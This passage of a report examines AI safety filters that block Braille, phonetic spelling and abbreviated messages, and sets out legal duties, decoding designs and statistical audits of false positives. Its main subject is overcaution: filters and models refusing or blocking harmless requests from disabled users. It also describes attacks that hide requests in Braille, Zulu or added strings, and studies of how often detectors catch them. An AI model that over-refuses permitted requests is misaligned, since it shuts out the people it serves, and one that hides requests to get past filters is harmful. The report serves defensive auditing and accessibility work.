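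Some parts of the standard are harder to apply. Clause 10.2 uses a European technical standard to set minimum requirements for an AI system's output, but doesn't list the kinds of messages the system must accept. The definition of harm partly fills this gap because it includes "failing to consider diverse modes of interaction", which describes a safety filter that ignores Braille. It is less clear whether blocking a message is an AI-assisted decision under clause 11.2.6, or whether clause 12.13.3 would require the chain to stop the filter or the whole chatbot.

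Accessibility Standards Canada requires organisations to set thresholds for unacceptable risk together with national disability organisations (clause 12.8.3). It doesn't set precise technical limits itself, such as an acceptable false-positive rate, because disabled people's needs vary and the technology changes quickly.

The standard uses "shall" for anything an organisation must do to comply, but compliance is voluntary unless a law, contract or other rule makes it compulsory. A customer in Toronto could use the standard as evidence of good practice, but would need a law under which to bring a claim.

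### Security and the burden of justification

None of these regimes gives a company a general right to exclude disabled people for security reasons. They differ in where a security argument fits into the legal analysis and who has to prove it.

| Regime | Where a security argument fits | Who has to justify the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| UN Convention | Mainly in whether an accommodation would be an undue burden | The text leaves this to national law |
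| European Accessibility Act | Only if accepting Braille would fundamentally alter the service or be a disproportionate burden | The business, in a written assessment |
| EU AI Act | In the duty to reduce systemic risks, but with no test for weighing them against access | No separate rule for accessibility |
| Equality Act, discrimination claims | In whether the block is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim | The business, once the customer has shown the basic facts |
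| Equality Act, adjustments | In whether a change is reasonable | The business, once the customer has pointed to a workable change |
| Canada's standard | In a risk assessment that includes disabled people | The organisation, if it chooses to comply |

Britain's proportionality test is the closest to the American rule on safety requirements, and a block on all Braille would be hard to defend under either. The European Accessibility Act has no comparable test, so a company with strong security reasons for a block might do better to argue that the Act doesn't cover Braille messages.

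The examples in Canada's standard allow AI when a person can step in. A school or university may use AI to watch for cheating in an exam, but a blind student, whose eye movements the software may misread, must be able to ask for a human supervisor without penalty. Airline staff may use facial recognition to check passports if a person can intervene at once. The standard treats facial recognition as inappropriate when it controls the entrance to a building and nobody can override it. The chain could do the same by keeping its filter and having a trained employee review blocked Braille.

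Where the business bears the burden of proof, the chain would need evidence it may not have. The AI company knows what the filter blocks and how often attackers use Braille, while the chain may see only that a message failed. In a British court, the chain could lose a case about a justified filter because its supplier wouldn't share the test results.

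## How can a defence catch hidden requests without blocking assistive writing?

Under most of these laws, the clothing chain would have to explain why it couldn't stop dangerous requests in a less harmful way. Website owners have faced a similar question for over twenty years because of CAPTCHAs, tests that visitors take to prove they are human, often by copying distorted letters from a picture.

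### What CAPTCHAs did to blind users

A picture CAPTCHA relies on a task that is easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading letters in an image. A screen reader is also a program, so it can't read the letters to a blind visitor. Web designers normally solve this by adding a text description of the picture, but for a CAPTCHA the description would give bots the answer.

The World Wide Web Consortium's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft it has not formally endorsed, reports that many websites added a spoken version of their CAPTCHAs. Bots can recognise speech too, so designers distorted the voices and added background noise. People who are both deaf and blind could use neither version. As programs got better at reading, designers also distorted the letters further, which made the tests harder for everyone.

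In *Blind and Human*, Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the difficulty came from poor design. They asked 67 people with visual impairments to try a standard audio CAPTCHA and four new ones. In the standard test, people typed letters and digits as they heard them, while their screen readers spoke each typed character over the recording. One new design left two seconds between characters. The other three asked for a single number at the end, such as the number of bird sounds. The last column of the table shows how many recordings automated recognition solved.

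| Audio test | Solved correctly | Average time | Recordings broken by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.9% | 53.6 seconds | 0 of 3 |
| Longer pauses | 76.2% | 35.4 seconds | 6 of 9 |
| Count one character | 86.9% | 32.7 seconds | 1 of 9 |
| Add and subtract | 89.2% | 31.7 seconds | 2 of 9 |
| Count one kind of sound | 70.3% | 31.1 seconds | None |

The standard test had only three recordings, so its score depends heavily on them. But earlier research that Fanelle and colleagues cite found a similar success rate for audio CAPTCHAs, about 50 percent. They warn that a determined attacker could break every design in the table, and they recommend the new designs only for low-risk uses such as comment forms.

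Speech recognition has since improved. In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven audio CAPTCHAs on AI systems and on 63 people, 36 of them visually impaired. The AI systems solved Google's version 70 to 97 percent of the time. Three people tried each recording, and all three succeeded at the first attempt on only 23 percent of Google's recordings. If each person had the same independent chance of success, it was about 62 percent. The AI systems probably did better than the people, so the test was admitting most bots and blocking some humans.

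W3C prefers checks that require no action from the visitor. A honeypot is a form field that most visitors never see but bots fill in. Hilton labels its honeypot "This field is for robots only" so that people using screen readers don't fill it in by mistake. A spam filter examines what the visitor posts and can pass doubtful posts to a moderator. W3C says a well-tuned spam filter can be as effective as a picture CAPTCHA, though its draft gives no figures. Some other invisible checks rely on collecting a lot of personal data.

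Of these alternatives, the spam filter is the most useful model for a chatbot. Blocking Braille takes print as a sign of good intentions, much as a CAPTCHA takes good sight or hearing as a sign of being human. It would be better to look at what the person is trying to do, which for a chatbot means reading the message.

### Decoding before judging

Braille codes are public, so a filter can read most Braille without having to guess. The process has four steps:

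1. Recognise that some or all of the message is in Braille.
2. Convert the Braille into print.
3. Run the print through the same classifier, with the same threshold, as any other message.
4. Block the message if its meaning is dangerous, and otherwise let the model answer.

The second step turns `,c y r1d ?8` into the harmless question "Can you read this?"

Unicode Braille is easy to recognise from its character numbers. For Braille ASCII, a file name ending in .brf is a strong clue. A filter could also try decoding the text and keep the result if it looks more like English than the original did. For example, decoding the Grade 2 version of the Annie Morton question would roughly double its characters per token. A filter that would use this measure to flag the Braille as suspicious could therefore also use it to confirm that the decoder had chosen the right code.

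The filter should keep the original text alongside the decoded version, because trial decoding will sometimes change text that was never in Braille. The initials "n h w l l h b" might come from an AAC user who wants help writing to a landlord. In Grade 2 Braille, each of those letters can stand for a whole word, so a decoder would produce "not have will like like have but".

For the second step, a company could use liblouis, a free library that several screen readers rely on. Its tables pair print characters with dot patterns and set conditions for their use, such as where a contraction may appear in a word. The program replaces characters with dots to produce Braille. To turn Braille back into print, it applies the same pairs in the opposite direction and runs any extra stages in reverse order, as the Liblouis manual explains.

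Zhang and colleagues have published a free toolkit built on liblouis. It converts between Braille ASCII, Unicode Braille and lists of dot numbers, and checks that all three represent the same cells. A filter that used this conversion could treat a BRF file and a line of Unicode Braille the same way.

The company also has to decide which version to send to the model. Sending only the print would usually give the user a better answer, since models read print much better than Grade 2 Braille. It would also be safer, because the model would receive exactly the text that the filter had checked. But a transcriber who asks whether a contraction is correct needs the model to receive the Braille, so the system would sometimes have to send both.

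If a user wants a reply in Braille, the model can write it in print, the filter can check it, and liblouis can then translate it. The model then doesn't have to write Braille, which even Opus did poorly. This also avoids back-translation from Braille to print, which the Liblouis manual describes as generally harder for software than translation into Braille.

These are good reasons to expect the design to work, but Zhang and colleagues used their tools to build and mark a reading test, not to protect a model. Someone would still have to measure how many dangerous Braille messages such a filter catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.

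### What decoding can't recover

According to the Liblouis manual, Braille omits some information found in print. In English Braille, a sign usually shows that a letter has an accent but not which accent, and some codes mark only the important capitals. These losses would rarely change whether a message is dangerous. Cells whose meaning depends on context are a bigger problem, because a program that mistakes a contraction for a punctuation mark may produce the wrong word.

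A filter can easily detect some translation failures. When liblouis encounters a dot pattern that its table doesn't define, it outputs the dot numbers by default, according to Liblouis. A filter could look for those numbers and treat that part of the message as unread. There is no such sign when liblouis translates a valid pattern into the wrong word, as when "Bldg." becomes "Blinddg."

A filter could look for further errors by translating the print back into Braille and comparing the result with the original. But a mismatch wouldn't always mean an error. A student who hasn't yet learned the contraction for "this" may spell the word out. Liblouis would translate it into print correctly, then use the contraction when translating it back. The comparison would also probably miss the error in "Blinddg.", because it translates back to the same Braille the user typed. Zhang and colleagues made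 a similar comparison, starting from print, when they built their test. They treated a mismatch as a reason to inspect the text rather than as proof of an error, and a filter should do the same.

Many messages will contain more than one format. A teacher may type a question in English and paste Braille below it, and a mathematics book may switch between literary Braille and Nemeth code. The filter then has to separate the parts and may have to try several codes on each, and every extra decoded version it checks adds a chance of a false positive. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of versions and blocked a message when any of four versions was flagged, it could block up to 0.2 percent of harmless messages, or 1 in 500. Garbled versions might be flagged more often than ordinary English. Checking only the original and the most readable version would limit false positives, but the filter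 would miss any danger that appeared only in a discarded version.

Typing errors also cause trouble, because a missing dot turns one valid cell into another. Huang and colleagues trained their Braille translator on text with missing and extra dots, so a similar model could translate input that liblouis turns into nonsense. But a trained model can also turn unclear Braille into a fluent sentence that the user never wrote, so its output is less reliable than a clean result from liblouis.

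Phonetic and dyslexic spelling has no published key, so a program that corrects single words has to guess what "shoos" means. A classifier that reads the whole sentence is more likely to get it right, because "shoos for school" almost certainly means "shoes for school". Anthropic suggests that targeted examples could train classifiers to distinguish allowed from forbidden content more precisely. The company doesn't mention spelling, but a developer could include harmless misspelled messages among those examples, along with harmful ones that contain similar errors.

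Initials such as "n h w l l h b" are even harder to decode because many sentences share them. Without the earlier conversation, no decoder can identify which sentence the writer meant.

### Messages the filter still can't judge

A company can handle a message that stays unclear after decoding in several ways, which differ mainly in who does the extra work.

| Option | Main cost | Who bears most of it |
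|---|---|---|
| Send the message to a stronger automatic check | Computing and a short delay | The company |
| Ask the user what they meant | Time and effort | The user, especially a slow typist |
| Block unreadable text only where the gravest harms are possible | Some lesser harms may get through | The public |
| Let users choose an input format | Building the setting, and stored data that may hint at a disability | The company and the user |
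| Explain the block and offer human help | Staff time, and a loss of privacy | The company and the user |

A stronger check is the best first choice because the user doesn't have to do anything. Because Braille is so rare, checking every Braille message this way would also add very little computation. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million messages, of which 1,000 are in Braille. A two-stage system like Anthropic's, which sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to its second stage, would already be checking 5.5 million of them. Adding every Braille message would increase that number by less than 0.02 percent. The second check must be able to read Braille, however, because a larger classifier that can't might repeat the first one's mistake.

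Asking the user is riskier, because an AAC user can take two to five minutes to give a ten-word answer to an open question such as "What did you mean?" The chatbot could instead show its best reading of the message and let the user accept it with one selection. A user who wrote "need help rite leter landlord heet brokin" would see the same words with standard spelling. The user's answer settles the wording, which the filter can then check and pass to the model. It shouldn't count as evidence of good intentions, since anyone can select "yes".

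Limiting strict rules to the most serious harms follows a principle W3C applies to CAPTCHAs. Under that principle, a site should assess its actual risk, use the mildest check that works, and make it stricter only if there is evidence of attacks.

But a filter can't sort a message by subject if it can't read it. For unreadable text, a company would have to base the rule on what the model could do if the message turned out to be dangerous. It might withhold such text from its most capable model and let a weaker one try to answer. The user might then get a worse answer.

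An input setting would help people who often send text in the same format. Screen readers already let users choose a Braille table, and a chatbot could offer a similar choice, such as "Unified English Braille, Grade 2". The filter could then try that code first. The setting should only select a decoder and never relax the filter's threshold. Anyone, including a sighted teacher, could then use it safely, and an attacker would gain nothing by switching it on.

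When the chatbot does block a message, the notice matters. W3C describes how Google's CAPTCHA service stopped offering some people the audio version and showed them a notice that their computer or network "may be sending automated queries". The notice gave them no other way to continue, so a blind person who depended on the audio was locked out and could not show that the system was wrong.

A better notice would explain that the chatbot couldn't read the format, if that was the reason, without accusing the user. It would appear as text that a screen reader can read aloud or send to a Braille display. It would keep the blocked message so a slow typist wouldn't have to write it again. The user could then convert the text to print, correct the chatbot's reading of it, or send it to a person.

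That person must be reachable in more than one way. W3C points out that identity checks by phone call exclude deaf people, while checks sent only as text exclude people without an accessible device for reading them. Email or text chat with staff would suit many deafblind users, provided the filter didn't block their messages there too.

Human review also reduces privacy. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind about help reading sensitive documents. Sixty percent of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 percent of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images. Many people evidently care who sees their documents, so a company should ask before it shows a blocked message to an employee. Someone who wrote about an illness may prefer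 to rewrite the message.

### Why users shouldn't have to declare a disability

Relaxing a filter only for users who say they are disabled would do little for security, because an attacker can also type "I am blind". If a company demanded proof, it would need something like a register of disabled users, and proof of blindness still wouldn't show that a message was harmless. W3C reports that people have proposed such registers as a way around CAPTCHAs, and that disabled people and their organisations usually oppose them strongly because of the privacy risks and the stigma.

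W3C distinguishes registers from services that people join by choice. Bookshare, for example, asks members to document a print disability because an international copyright treaty limits who may use the books. No such limit applies to a chatbot that reads Braille, and a sighted person can use the decoder without causing harm.

*When Disability Disclosure Travels*, published in September 2026, reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant, for instance, asks for answers without needless asterisks, which a screen reader may read aloud. None of the participants suggested that the assistant should ask about disability. One would have answered such a question, while another was uncomfortable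 with questions that build a profile.

Naming a condition didn't always help. One participant told an assistant about their spinal muscular atrophy, which prevents them from standing, and it still warned them not to stand up too quickly. A filter would have similar difficulty using "I have dyslexia", because people with dyslexia spell in many different ways. Describing the spelling itself, as in "I spell words the way they sound", reveals less about the writer and is more useful to the system.

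Assistants that remember past conversations can also bring up a disability when it isn't relevant. After one participant mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning, the assistant followed every suggestion of an evening glass of water with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap. Another participant described their disability in an assistant's settings and was later turned down quickly for an internship at the company that made it. They wondered whether the company had looked at their chat history. They had no evidence of this, but such a worry could make people reluctant to declare a disability just to get a message past a filter.

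Seven of the 12 welcomed memory because it saved them from repeating explanations, which matters most to people who type slowly. An input setting could provide this benefit by storing "accept Grade 2 Braille" and nothing about the person. The system shouldn't conclude from a Braille message that the user is blind. If an assistant does infer a disability, the researchers recommend that it show the user the inference and let them correct or delete it.

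The study had 12 participants, most of them experienced with technology, and it wasn't about safety filters. It shows why some disabled people prefer to state a need, but not how many do.

### Would decoding give attackers a way in?

Security staff could object that any special treatment of Braille will attract people who want to hide something. The CAPTCHA results give this objection some support, because adding pauses to the standard audio test made it easier for speech recognition software as well as for blind people.

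Decoding Braille gives the filter the same words it would have had in print, whereas an exemption would let Braille through unchecked. With decoding, writing a dangerous request in Braille would have no advantage over typing it normally. Decoding can at most make Braille as safe as print, because the filter would still miss whatever it misses in print.

Decoding braille before filtering it works best when the system sends only the decoded text to the model. If liblouis, the braille translator, garbles a passage that the model could have understood, the model receives only the garbled version, and the hidden meaning is lost. If the decoded text is in another code, the filter can apply the rule it uses for that code in print.

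The reply is weaker when the model needs the original Braille, as it does for the transcriber's question, because the filter has checked one reading of the cells and the model may arrive at another. With Claude Opus 4.8, the danger is probably small in Grade 2, which it reads poorly. The danger is larger in Grade 1, which Opus reads well, though liblouis should also make fewer mistakes there because Grade 1 has no contractions. Newer models may read Grade 2 much better, so a company shouldn't rely on the model reading it poorly. It could check the model's answer as well as the question, and send the original Braille only when the task requires it.

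The decoder is also one more program that handles text from strangers. The March release of Liblouis, version 3.37.0, fixed many security problems (Liblouis, 2026). A company that used the library would have to install such updates promptly and keep the decoder separate from the rest of its system. This is routine work, but a simple block on Braille wouldn't require it.

Decoding mostly fails for misspelled and abbreviated text, because there is no key that would let a filter recover the exact words. The company has to rely on a classifier that understands irregular English, which will sometimes block harmless text and sometimes miss harmful requests. Blocking all unclear text would shut out some people with dyslexia and some AAC users, while allowing all of it would help anyone who misspells words on purpose to hide a request. Showing the user a corrected version and sending only that version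 to the model would reduce both problems, but it would add a step for people who may already find writing slow.

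## How should a filter be audited for harm to disabled users?

A team can audit a filter by sending it the same harmless requests in print and in the forms disabled people use, then comparing the results pair by pair. BrailleBench compared answers this way but had no access to any filter's decisions. Zhang and colleagues list safety mechanisms among the things future Braille tests should measure. A company that runs a filter could do this kind of audit now, and outsiders could do much of it through the company's programming interface.

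### The same request in every form

The team starts with a harmless request in print, such as "How do I write to my landlord about a broken heater?", and makes these versions of it:

| Version | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Print | The baseline |
| The same print, sent again | Shows how much results vary by chance |
| Grade 1 and Grade 2 Braille ASCII | Tests the text found in Braille files |
| Grade 1 and Grade 2 Unicode Braille | Tests for rules about dot characters |
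| Grade 2 Braille in an uploaded BRF file | Tests the checks on files |
| Phonetic spelling ("How do I rite to my landlord about a broken heeter?") | Tests spelling by sound |
| Print with the same number of random typos | Shows whether any error has the same effect |
| AAC-style text ("write landlord heater broken") | Tests clipped messages |
| Base64 and a Caesar cipher | Shows whether the filter treats Braille like other encodings |

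Sending the print version twice follows *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. The method also uses positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. For a filter audit, the team could temporarily add a rule that blocks all Braille and confirm that the audit detects it.

The requests should cover everyday subjects and harmless subjects close to the filter's target. A filter against chemical weapons might pass the landlord question in Braille but block a Braille question about school chemistry, because it can read only some of the words. The team should report results for the two kinds of request separately.

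The team should send each version of a message in a separate conversation, in random order and from several accounts. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can apply stricter limits to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If blocked messages counted towards this flag, one false positive could change how the system treated the rest of the audit. The team could test for this separately by sending a run of Braille messages from one account, followed by a question in print.

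### Recording what happened

For each message, the team records one of these outcomes:

| Outcome | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Answered | The requested model gives a correct, useful answer |
| Answered with a disclaimer | A warning or hedge comes before the answer |
| Answered by another model | A label or notice shows that the system switched |
| Misunderstood | The reply answers a different question |
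| Asked for clarification | The model asks what the user meant |
| Refused by the model | The reply declines the task in words |
| Blocked by the filter | The filter's log or the label on the reply shows a block |
| Failed for another reason | The reply reached its token limit, or the system returned an error |

A company can also rerun each blocked message with the filter off to see whether the model would have understood it. The company's logs are more informative than the labels available to outsiders because they can include the filter's score. If Grade 2 Braille raises the scores of most harmless requests, the company can detect the problem before the filter blocks many of them.

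Many audits of bias set refusals aside and judge only the answers. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested what this practice hides. They asked three small models how they would feel about dealing with Americans and North Koreans who had various mental health conditions, for example as tenants or co-workers. In a second set of prompts, they asked what action to take. Each set produced 360 responses.

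Only Llama 3.1 refused any prompts. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. An audit that excluded refusals would have missed this gap.

When Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and ran them through seven tools that score text for bias, none of the tools identified the gap. Without the refusals, one word-list tool had rated responses about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. Including them lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains few biased words. Another tool's ratio rose, but only because its list of hurtful words includes "can", which matched "I can't".

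These tools score one response at a time, so they can't detect that a model refuses one group more often than another. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the quality of the answers. The same reasoning applies to blocked messages. If a filter blocked 90 of 100 Braille messages and the model answered the other 10 well, an audit of the answers alone would give the system a perfect score.

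The study can't show how common such gaps are, since only one small model refused, and prompts about North Korea may trigger refusals related to sanctions. Software can also easily miscount refusals. The study's search for phrases such as "I can't" initially missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe, and without them the second set's ratio would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76. Such a search would also miss a refusal written in Unicode Braille, so the audit team should translate replies into print first and check a sample by hand.

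Answers from a substitute model need their own category because counting them as successes or failures can change the result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of tasks in one firm's tests, and that firm included the substitute's answers in its score. Another firm published two scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

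An audit should also check for misunderstandings, because a small error can reverse the meaning of a request. In one photograph of Braille that Jangra and colleagues tested, a model read "like to" as "cannot". People who know the original request should check a sample of the answers, including fluent ones.

### Harmful requests and the choice of threshold

The audit needs to include harmful requests in the same forms as the harmless ones, such as Braille, because a filter that let everything through would never block a harmless message. These requests should come from an existing safety test and be sent with the company's permission. If a request gets past the filter, the team should check whether the model gave useful help. A model that couldn't read the Braille would have given the user nothing useful, even though the filter missed the request.

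Developers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the chance that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless message. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many attacks a filter catches, or how many harmless messages it blocks, at the threshold a company chooses.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied how much the choice of threshold matters. They tested a perplexity filter and four detectors that read signals inside a language model, running all five on four models against twelve families of attack. They first set each threshold to flag 5 percent of harmless messages in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to messages from real chatbot users.

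One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of harmless messages in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations. On WildChat, another such collection, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5 percent target for flagging harmless messages. The researchers set each threshold using only 200 Dolly prompts, but sampling error alone would rarely push the rate above about 9 percent. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat instead, it flagged fewer harmless messages there, so the gap came from the kind of text rather than the number of examples.

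Setting the threshold on real messages brought false positives back to about 5 percent but let more attacks through. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate fell from 96.5 to 57 percent. Detection also varied widely between attacks. MTK had an AUROC of 0.90 for harmful requests translated into Zulu, but caught only 3.4 percent of them on Llama 2. Another attack adds a specially chosen string to a request. MTK caught 11.4 percent of these requests when it flagged 5.4 percent of harmless messages, and all of them when it flagged 7.6 percent.

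At a stricter false-positive target of 1 percent, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6 percent of attacks on average. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the false-positive rate on realistic traffic and the detection rate for each family of attack, both at the threshold a company would use.

An auditor should set the threshold on real user messages, then measure each form of text separately at that threshold. Real messages alone wouldn't protect Braille users, because they may include almost no Braille. Raising the threshold only for Braille would reduce false positives, but the Llama 2 results suggest it could also let many more attacks through.

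The study also gives developers a reason to repeat the whole audit after a repair. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a third of MTK's harmful reference examples from one dataset with examples resembling the added-string attack. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the other families from 47.2 to 9.5 percent. Adding harmful Braille examples to a filter could similarly weaken its detection of other attacks. Both tested models are small and older, and the attackers didn't adapt to the detectors, so the percentages don't apply to current commercial filters.

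### How many messages the audit needs

If a filter flags a share *p* of harmless messages, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately:

95% upper bound on the false-positive rate = 3 ÷ *n*

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that finding no cases doesn't prove that a treatment is free of the side effect.

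| Harmless messages sent, with none flagged | The true rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The team would need about 6,000 Grade 2 Braille messages, with none flagged, to show that a filter flags less than 0.05 percent of Grade 2 Braille. That is the overall rate Anthropic reported for its filter. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups, but each subgroup needs its own sample. If the 6,000 messages were spread across seven forms, there would be too few to support the claim for any one form.

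Even a good filter could fail this test, since one with a true rate of 0.01 percent would have about a 45 percent chance of flagging at least one of 6,000 messages. With one flag, the upper bound rises to about 0.08 percent, and the team would need about 9,500 messages in total to bring it back to 0.05 percent. The team should decide how many messages to send and how many flags to allow before it starts, because adding messages until the result looks good would make the bound unreliable.

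Severe problems are much easier to find. If a filter blocks 10 percent of Grade 2 messages, a test of 30 messages has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one block. A small company could therefore check for the worst failures in an afternoon. Testing each of the seven assistive versions in the table with 6,000 messages would take 42,000 messages, about half as many as one security scanner that companies already use sends by default.

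These calculations require independent messages. Suppose the team sends 600 requests ten times each and the filter always makes the same decision about the same text. The repeats add no information, so 6,000 messages without a flag would show only that the rate is probably below 0.5 percent. Close paraphrases cause a milder form of the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore treats each question and its paraphrases as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

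Ignoring the problem can make results look far more precise than they are. The correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one, according to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), as cited in Chandrahas (2026). Chandrahas's *evalci*, a free software package for comparing test results, includes a function that makes the correction.

### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical audit, a team sends 1,000 different harmless requests, each once in print and once in Grade 2 Braille ASCII, and records whether the filter blocks each version.

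| | Braille passed | Braille blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Print passed** | 985 | 11 |
| **Print blocked** | 3 | 1 |

The filter blocked 4 print messages (0.4 percent) and 12 Braille messages (1.2 percent). Each request appears in both forms, so differences in subject can't explain the gap.

McNemar's test is designed for paired yes-or-no results like these. It ignores the 986 pairs in which both versions had the same outcome and looks at the 14 in which only one was blocked. If the form of the text made no difference, each of those 14 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The team therefore needs the chance that 14 tosses split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3:

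exact p-value = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364) ÷ 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.057

The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads, and doubling the sum covers both directions. This result falls just short of statistical significance at the common 0.05 standard.

Another version of the test, called mid-p, gives half weight to the split the team observed. It subtracts 364 ÷ 2¹⁴ from the result above, leaving about 0.035, which is significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the two versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The exact test wrongly reported a difference 2 percent of the time on average, well below the intended 5 percent, so it is overly cautious and misses more real differences. Mid-p averaged 3.5 percent and never exceeded 5 percent. They recommend mid-p, but Chandrahas's package uses the exact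 test when fewer than 25 pairs disagree. The team should choose one before seeing the results.

A p-value also doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter. Here, the gap is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.5. If the team had decided in advance to accept a gap of no more than 0.5 points, the filter would fail under either version of the test, because the data are compatible with a much larger gap. Setting a limit in advance, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does, also prevents a company from running a tiny audit, finding no significant difference and declaring the filter fair.

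Testing seven assistive versions makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant difference by chance. Holm's method, a standard correction, would multiply the smallest of seven p-values by seven, turning 0.035 into about 0.25. When Chandrahas applied such a correction to a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

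The team could avoid some of this loss by naming one main comparison in advance, such as Grade 2 Braille ASCII against print. If another form gives a suspicious result, the team should retest that form with new messages instead of dismissing the result after the correction. Following up a false alarm only takes some more testing, while missing a real problem could leave a user locked out.

### Where the test text comes from

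Transcription software can turn thousands of print requests into matching Braille at almost no cost. The toolkit from Zhang and colleagues also keeps the original text beside each Braille version. The team should record the software version, because an update could change the Braille. This method leaves out features of Braille as people write it in practice, including missing dots, older codes, private shorthand and switches between grades halfway through a message.

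Simulated errors cover some of these gaps. A program can remove dots from Braille cells or apply the kinds of misspelling that researchers have found in texts by children with dyslexia. It can also drop the short words that a slow typist might leave out. But a simulation contains only the errors its designer thought of, and those may not match the errors made by adults, people who use spelling correction or people who type with one switch.

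Text written by disabled people is the best check on both methods. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* offers a partial model for recruiting testers. The researchers recruited through disability organisations and online groups, then prioritised groups that few respondents belonged to. They offered captions, breaks, split sessions and the option to answer in writing, and paid each person $20 for an interview that typically lasted about an hour. They removed names and other identifying details from the transcripts.

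The advertisements described a study of everyday AI use so that people wouldn't think about disclosure beforehand. An audit could similarly ask testers to write requests as they normally would, rather than to produce "dyslexic" or "AAC" text. The consent form should still explain the purpose, who will read the text, whether the team will publish it and how to withdraw it.

To make pairs, the team can write a standard print version of each tester's message and ask the tester to confirm that the meaning is the same. The team should pay testers for their time rather than per message. At 5 words a minute, a 20-word request takes four minutes to write, so 100 requests would take less than seven hours and 6,000 would take 400 hours.

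Auditors therefore can't realistically collect enough real writing by AAC users to show that a filter's error rate is below 0.05 percent. More practically, they could generate the large samples with software and use a few hundred real messages to check whether the filter treats real and simulated messages the same way. If it blocks real messages more often, the simulation lacks something in them that triggers the filter.

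Testers may still be unrepresentative. In the interview study, only one of the twelve participants reported a speech or communication disability. Auditors who recruited the same way would probably find Braille readers but very few AAC users. They may need to recruit AAC users through speech therapists or AAC organisations. People who gave up on chatbots after repeated blocks would be even harder to find, though their messages matter most to the audit.

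### Monitoring live traffic

An audit before launch can't cover everything users will send, and a company may change a filter without releasing a new model. Constantin reported that Anthropic did this when it loosened Fable 5's biology filter. Companies should repeat a short version of the audit after every such change and monitor real messages between audits.

The system can check for harm to disabled users by recording the form of the text and nothing about the writer. A small program could sort messages into categories such as "contains Unicode Braille", "decodes as Braille ASCII", "many misspelled words" and "very short, with few function words". The system would then count the messages and blocks in each category every week. It wouldn't need to keep the text or the account name. It also wouldn't label anyone as disabled, since a sighted teacher who pasted a student's notes would fall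 into the same category as the student.

Users could still be identified from small counts. If a company offered its chatbot to one school and recorded a single Braille message in a week, staff might guess who had sent it. The company could combine weeks or customers until each published count reached a minimum, such as 20 messages, though this would delay the discovery of a problem.

Anonymous counts also can't show whether 50 blocks affected 50 people or one person 50 times. Giving each user a random code that is deleted after a day would help distinguish these cases, but would reduce privacy somewhat. Even without such a code, a sudden fall in Braille messages after a filter update would be a warning sign, because people whose messages are blocked may stop sending them.

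Live counts don't show which blocks were mistakes. Staff would have to read the messages to find out, and they should do so only with the user's permission or under rules that already apply to safety reviews. A higher block rate for Braille is therefore a reason to run the paired audit, which uses requests the team knows are harmless.

Complaints are useful but can't replace either method. *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025) examines the barriers that blind and low-vision people face when they use reporting and blocking tools on Facebook and X. As the quotation in its title suggests, users may blame themselves for a fault in the design. A chatbot user who gets a blank reply could easily do the same.

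### What the company should publish

A public report should let readers see how the filter treats each form of text and how much evidence supports each figure. It could contain the following:

| Item | Detail |
|---|---|
| System tested | Model, filter version, settings and date |
| Test text | Number of independent requests in each form, and how many came from disabled writers |
| Harmless requests | Every outcome for each form, including blocks, refusals and misunderstandings |
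| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for each rate and for each gap from print |
| Harmful requests | Detection rate for each form at the same threshold |
| Live traffic | Messages and blocks for each form, where the counts are large enough |
| Repairs | Problems found, what the company changed and the results of a new test |

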